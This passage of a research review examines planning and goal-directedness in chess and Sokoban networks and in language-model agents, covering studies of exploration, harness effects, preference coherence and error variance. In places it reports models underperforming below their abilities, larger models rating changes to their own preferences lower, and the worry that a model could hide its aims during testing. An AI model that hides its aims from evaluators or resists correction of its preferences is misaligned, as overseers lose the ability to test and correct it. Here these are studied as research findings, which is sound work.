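Lin and colleagues found another sign of look-ahead. The internal features that mattered most for the network's two leading moves overlapped by only 7% on average. The network seems to work out its candidate moves in parallel, through largely separate features, which is quite unlike Stockfish's search. Its planning and its habits both run through the same layers.

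### New boards and new aims

Planners of different kinds can play equally well on familiar boards and differ on unfamiliar ones. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on Ruoss and colleagues' positions to name the best move directly. They left out every board on which a side had more pieces of some type than it starts with, such as three queens, and tested the network on boards of that kind. It made legal moves 97% of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice on only 30% of the boards, compared with 56% on ordinary ones. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal and 2% matched Stockfish's, although White is so far ahead on those boards that many other moves may also win. The network's knowledge of the rules carried over to unfamiliar boards much better than its judgement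 of which move was best.

In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, Mészáros and colleagues' network played worse than programs that search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the rating of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network fell from about 2750 in standard chess to nearer amateur level in Chess960. Because search works from the rules, it can look ahead from an unfamiliar starting position as easily as from the usual one, although its evaluations of unfamiliar positions may be less reliable.

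The Sokoban agent's learned planning also carried over to some unfamiliar levels. Bush and colleagues show it forming plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, and revising them when walls appeared or disappeared. They give examples but no success rates to compare with the chess figures. Still, the examples are what one would expect from a process that works out a route afresh. The agent learned that process on Sokoban, and nobody knows how different a task could be before it stopped working.

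Giving a game-playing system a new aim is a harder test than giving it a new board. Even a planner in its own piece of code may have an aim built into it. Stockfish's code, for example, is written for games won by checkmate, so it can't play the chess variant Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. Mészáros and colleagues therefore used a version of Stockfish that programmers had adapted for variants.

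An engineer could easily make Ruoss and colleagues' program play to lose by having it pick the move with the lowest score instead of the highest, though it wouldn't do so perfectly, since the scores assume good play afterwards. Mészáros and colleagues' network learned only which move is best, so its output is a poor guide to which move is worst. To give the Sokoban agent a new goal, an engineer would have to retrain it or find where the network represents the old goal, if it does so in any one place.

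## How language-model agents act on goals and preferences

A language-model agent's goal is usually a sentence someone typed, so researchers don't have to search the network for it. They can change the sentence and rerun the same model. They can also ask the model what the goal requires and then watch what it does, which lets them measure the gap between accepting a goal and pursuing it.

Researchers have measured three different things that writers call "coherence": whether a model's stated preferences fit together, how well it pursues a goal someone gives it, and whether it contains a mechanism that produces the preferences or the pursuit. The shared name makes them easy to confuse, but a good result on one is little evidence about the others.

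### Working out the right button

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave each language model a row of coloured buttons and 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could. Each button's reward varied randomly around its own average, and the model had to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

A standard method is to press every button once and then keep pressing the one with the highest value of

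average payout so far + √(1/n),

where n is the number of times the player has pressed it. A button that averaged 0.5 over four presses scores 1.0. One that paid 0.3 on its only press scores 1.3, so the player tries it again.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations gave the right button 87% of the time. But even when they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

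This is close to Blackburn's Tortoise, which agrees that lettuce is better but does not choose it. The model had just written down the right answer, but its habit of sticking with the best button so far outweighed the calculation, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles. A few lines of ordinary code that read the model's scores and pressed the button with the highest one would have been right about 87% of the time. Still, the habit is reasonable, and models that play this way earn much more than a player who presses at random, so the model did not resemble the man on the windowsill.

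Schmied and colleagues also trained two smaller versions of Gemma 2 by reinforcement learning, with the payouts as the reward. Both then played better, and the share of buttons that the smaller one tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding a point of reward each time it tried a new button raised that share from 50% to 70%. This bonus worked, unlike the engineer's bonus for good planning at the junction, because a learning algorithm used it to update the model.

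In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, training raised the smallest version's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. The evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter version but trained the smaller ones. Gemma 2 is also far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to them.

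### Ability and effort

When a model does badly at a task, it may lack the skill or it may fail to use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual score − random score) / (full-ability score − random score).

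The full-ability score is estimated by testing the model on each part of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it did in those tests.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, that the model would average 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is its only job, and that it actually averages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice. A model that is bad at measuring could still score 1 by doing its best.

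Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, though both seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and the extra length of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them.

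The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, even in a test where a tower kept collapsing and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general disposition, which is the sense of "architecture" that the practical regress supports.

Everitt and colleagues also tried telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which is about as close as a prompt can get to adding the further goal of pursuing one's goals effectively. This helped somewhat, and telling the model that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its abilities allowed.

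A model with a low score may still be using all its ability. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block only once might be serving those goals as well as the one in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues accept this and claim to measure only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing the model build more towers would not show which explanation is right, because the same behaviour could come from a weak planner or a preference for brevity.

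The method also assumes that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always did, although the researchers had to nudge them to look beyond their first arrangement. The researchers left out reasoning models, which was a serious omission by 2026. These models write long chains of thought before they answer, and the researchers excluded them because they often invented replies from the simulated world.

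*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* approaches the problem of ability differently, by changing an agent's surroundings without changing how hard the task is. The agent coped well with these changes and with tasks that had intermediate goals. But its behaviour was also affected by things that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task, which an agent pursuing only the goal in its instructions would have ignored.

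### The same model in different software

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tests how much the harness, the software around the model, affects results. It compares five models in three harnesses on the same questions. One harness alternates between reasoning and acting, another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third has the model write a plan before carrying it out.

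Changing only the harness shifted Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by as much as 28 percentage points. Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from the more structured harnesses on these questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar cases, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

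*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of programming agents, found much smaller effects. For two of its three models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. Overall, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

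These percentages understate the harness's importance. If half of all attempts succeed, 0.3% of the variance means the harnesses' success rates typically differ from the average by almost 3 percentage points. But a 28-point gap between two harnesses would be about 8% of the variance, so the two studies' results do differ. One likely reason is that Starace compared harnesses that organize planning in different ways, while *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three general programming harnesses.

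The harness can also change how much work an agent does for the same result. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (pieces of text) per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment banking tasks, found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large effect on running time. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test on scientific work, neither of two harnesses was consistently better across four models.

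Some differences between harnesses have nothing to do with planning, so we can't treat Starace's 28 points as the amount of planning that the software contributes. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, two harnesses gave agents a different version of a standard program from the one the grader used. In 13 attempts, an agent rebuilt part of its software with that version and the grader crashed. But the comparisons show that a model and a goal together don't determine a policy, which supports Guo and colleagues' decision to define the agent as the model and harness together.

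*SWE-Bench Pro V2* also shows a different kind of failure from the tower tasks of 2025. The typical failed attempt produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, so these agents failed after a lot of work. That effort does not make them fully goal-directed, because an agent can work for hours without using the ability that would have solved the problem.

### Choosing between two outcomes

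In all of these tests, someone gave the model its goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether models also have consistent preferences of their own. They took 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders.

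They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

matched the model's choices as well as possible. Φ turns the difference into a probability, using the normal bell curve. If kayaks have an average of 1 and parrots 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time.

The fit was better for larger models, and their preferences were less often circular. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of all groups of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if they answered by tossing coins. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

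If the exploitation argument is right, we should expect this of more capable systems, but exploitation may not be the cause. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities also became more similar as the models got larger, and suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. A model could acquire consistent preferences by learning from consistent writers, without ever losing anything through inconsistency.

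Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also tended to give lower ratings to outcomes in which their own preferences reversed. Mazeika and colleagues point out that these ratings do not show the models resist such changes.

### Wording, order and gaps

The order of the options can affect the answer. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o chose whichever came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference. In support, they found that averaging over the two orders made the utilities fit much better. Translating or rephrasing the questions also changed the utilities little.

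But the model might have a preferential gap, like Thornley's woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Changing the sum by thousands of dollars can't settle this, since she too might choose the egg if it came with $7,000. A better test would be to offer a choice between the car and $2,900, because a model that was exactly indifferent at $3,000 would choose the car in both orders.

If the model still chose whichever option came first, it could lose money when acting as an agent. A dealer could offer it a car for $3,000, listing the car first, and then offer to buy the car back for $2,900, listing the money first. The agent would end up $100 poorer. Averaging the results from the two orders hides this weakness, because indifference and a gap both appear as a 50% chance of choosing each option.

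Later models have the same problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models can be consistent about economic content, such as risk, while their choices still depend on where an option appears and which other options are offered.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test using some of the same outcomes. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from least to most attractive. A series about receiving an apartment might run from a bare room to a fully furnished home. They then compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

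They counted how often all seven versions came out in order, with the model's reasoning switched off and on:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

These figures look worse than they are because a single small reversal makes a whole series fail. If each of the six steps between versions had an independent 95% chance of going the right way, only 74% of the series would pass. A model could do quite well on Mazeika and colleagues' pairwise test but score poorly here.

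The findings on size are harder to reconcile. Mini did better than the full-sized model with reasoning on or off, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence generally rose with capability. Three models from one family can't overturn a trend across 23, but they are newer and were tested more strictly. Consistency may have risen with capability up to about the level of GPT-4o, and less predictably after that.

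Switching reasoning on helped all three models. This is easier to explain if a model partly works out its preferences when asked, and does so more consistently when it can reason first, than if it simply looks them up in a stored ranking.

Whether a model's answers are consistent also depends on how strict the test is. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models judge how much a person would pay for various things. If someone would pay €40 for a lamp and €25 for a clock, they should pay €15 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' answers broke this rule so often that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. Mazeika and colleagues tested choices rather than amounts of money, so the two results are compatible. The models in the 2026 study were also judging other people's preferences, which they might do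 badly even if their own were consistent.

### Preferences that do not improve the work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the others.

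The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. The model had ranked this outcome highly for half of the entries and low for the other half. Other language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcome.

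| First entry | Second entry | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize | Low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Prize funds something harmful | No prize | 40.5% |

The preferred prize made no reliable difference. An instruction to try hard had a clear effect, so the models were not already doing their best, and the judges could tell good work from bad. But the instruction also made entries longer, and the judges tended to favour longer entries, so some of the improvement may just be length.

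These models resembled Yudkowsky's imaginary mind. They ranked outcomes consistently, but nothing connected that ranking to the quality of their writing. The instruction to try hard did affect the quality, because training had taught the models to follow instructions.

There are also more ordinary explanations. A model may not believe that the competition is real, or its developers may have trained it to do equally good work whatever cause the work serves, as most users would want. But the harmful prizes did lower the quality of the work, so information about a prize can affect it. For these prizes, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and that training may explain the effect.

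The result seems to conflict with a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, but both can be correct. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Naming a painting is another way of stating a preference. Only Zhou and Ackerman tested whether preferences motivate work, in this case writing a better abstract as a means of winning the prize.

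Other researchers try to avoid the problem by inferring preferences from what models do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that preferences estimated from choices under uncertainty describe a model's actions substantially better than its stated preferences do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) adds that the choices must be real, and criticizes an earlier experiment for treating answers about hypothetical cases as revealed preferences when the model had no reason to think it was facing a real choice.

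This approach may well predict behaviour better, but like any form of revealed preference, it can't detect when an agent fails to pursue what it prefers. If we inferred the preferences of Zhou and Ackerman's models only from the essays the models wrote, we would conclude that the models didn't care who received the prize.

### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" in yet another sense. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

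Error = Bias² + Variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error.

The measure can be misleading. Suppose a program scores 1 if it passes a certain test and 0 if it fails. If one model's programs pass 90% of the time, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90%. If another model's programs pass 10% of the time, its squared bias is 0.81 and its variance is still 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 10%. The better model counts as more incoherent because its few remaining errors are irregular.

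In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance (its error-incoherence). Because harder questions need more reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence even though they were about equally accurate.

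Model size had no such consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with size, and the rise was noisy. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a simple optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

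In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM replies that the small networks missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. This objection is fair because bias measures where the steps end up on average, and a network that is bad at taking steps can end up in the wrong place whatever its objective.

RobertM also argues that a high share of variance in a very capable model's error shows little about whether the model is safe. If its variance were 0.001 and its squared bias 0.000001, nearly all its error would be variance, but it might still be good at pursuing a goal people did not want. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, answered that such a model would at least not pursue the same unwanted goal from one run to the next. RobertM's worry still applies to a model that hides its aims during testing, because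 the tests would then measure only its ordinary mistakes.

The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, but its explanation is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, even if longer reasoning did not make the models less steady. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

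In reply to such criticism, the researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured. Their measure differs from preference coherence. The traveller with circular preferences buys the same three tickets every time, so her error-incoherence is zero, as is that of the man who always stays on the windowsill. The study therefore neither supports nor contradicts the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported, and it doesn't test whether capable systems lose their circular preferences.

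Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing the bias. If a model has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08, averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance to 0.01, and variance falls from 80% of the error to 33%. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average actions such as sending an email. A harness could still sample eight drafts from the model before sending one, which would put more of the pursuit of the goal outside the model.

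### Signs of utilities inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for a mechanism behind the choices by training simple probes to estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it processed a description of that outcome alone. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices. So the internal activity contains information about how much the model favours an outcome, even when no alternative is presented.

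However, a probe can find information that the model does not use or uses for only one purpose. The utilities that the probes find might influence the model's answers to "A or B" questions and nothing else, which would fit what Zhou and Ackerman found. The same limitation applies to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, which uses probes to look for information about the goal before and after an agent reasons.

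Training can change how a model chooses. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes training an open-source model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion. The researchers then recovered that degree accurately from the model's choices on menus it had not seen in training. The model had learned a general rule, although its choices alone can't show where in the network the rule is or whether it affects anything else the model does.

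Editing the network would be a stronger test, as it was for the Sokoban agent. Researchers could find the activity that represents a high utility for some outcome, change it to represent a low one, and repeat the forced choices and the writing competition. If only the choices changed, the representation would be part of how the model answers questions about its preferences. If the model also began to write better or worse depending on the prize, the representation would be part of how it pursues a goal.
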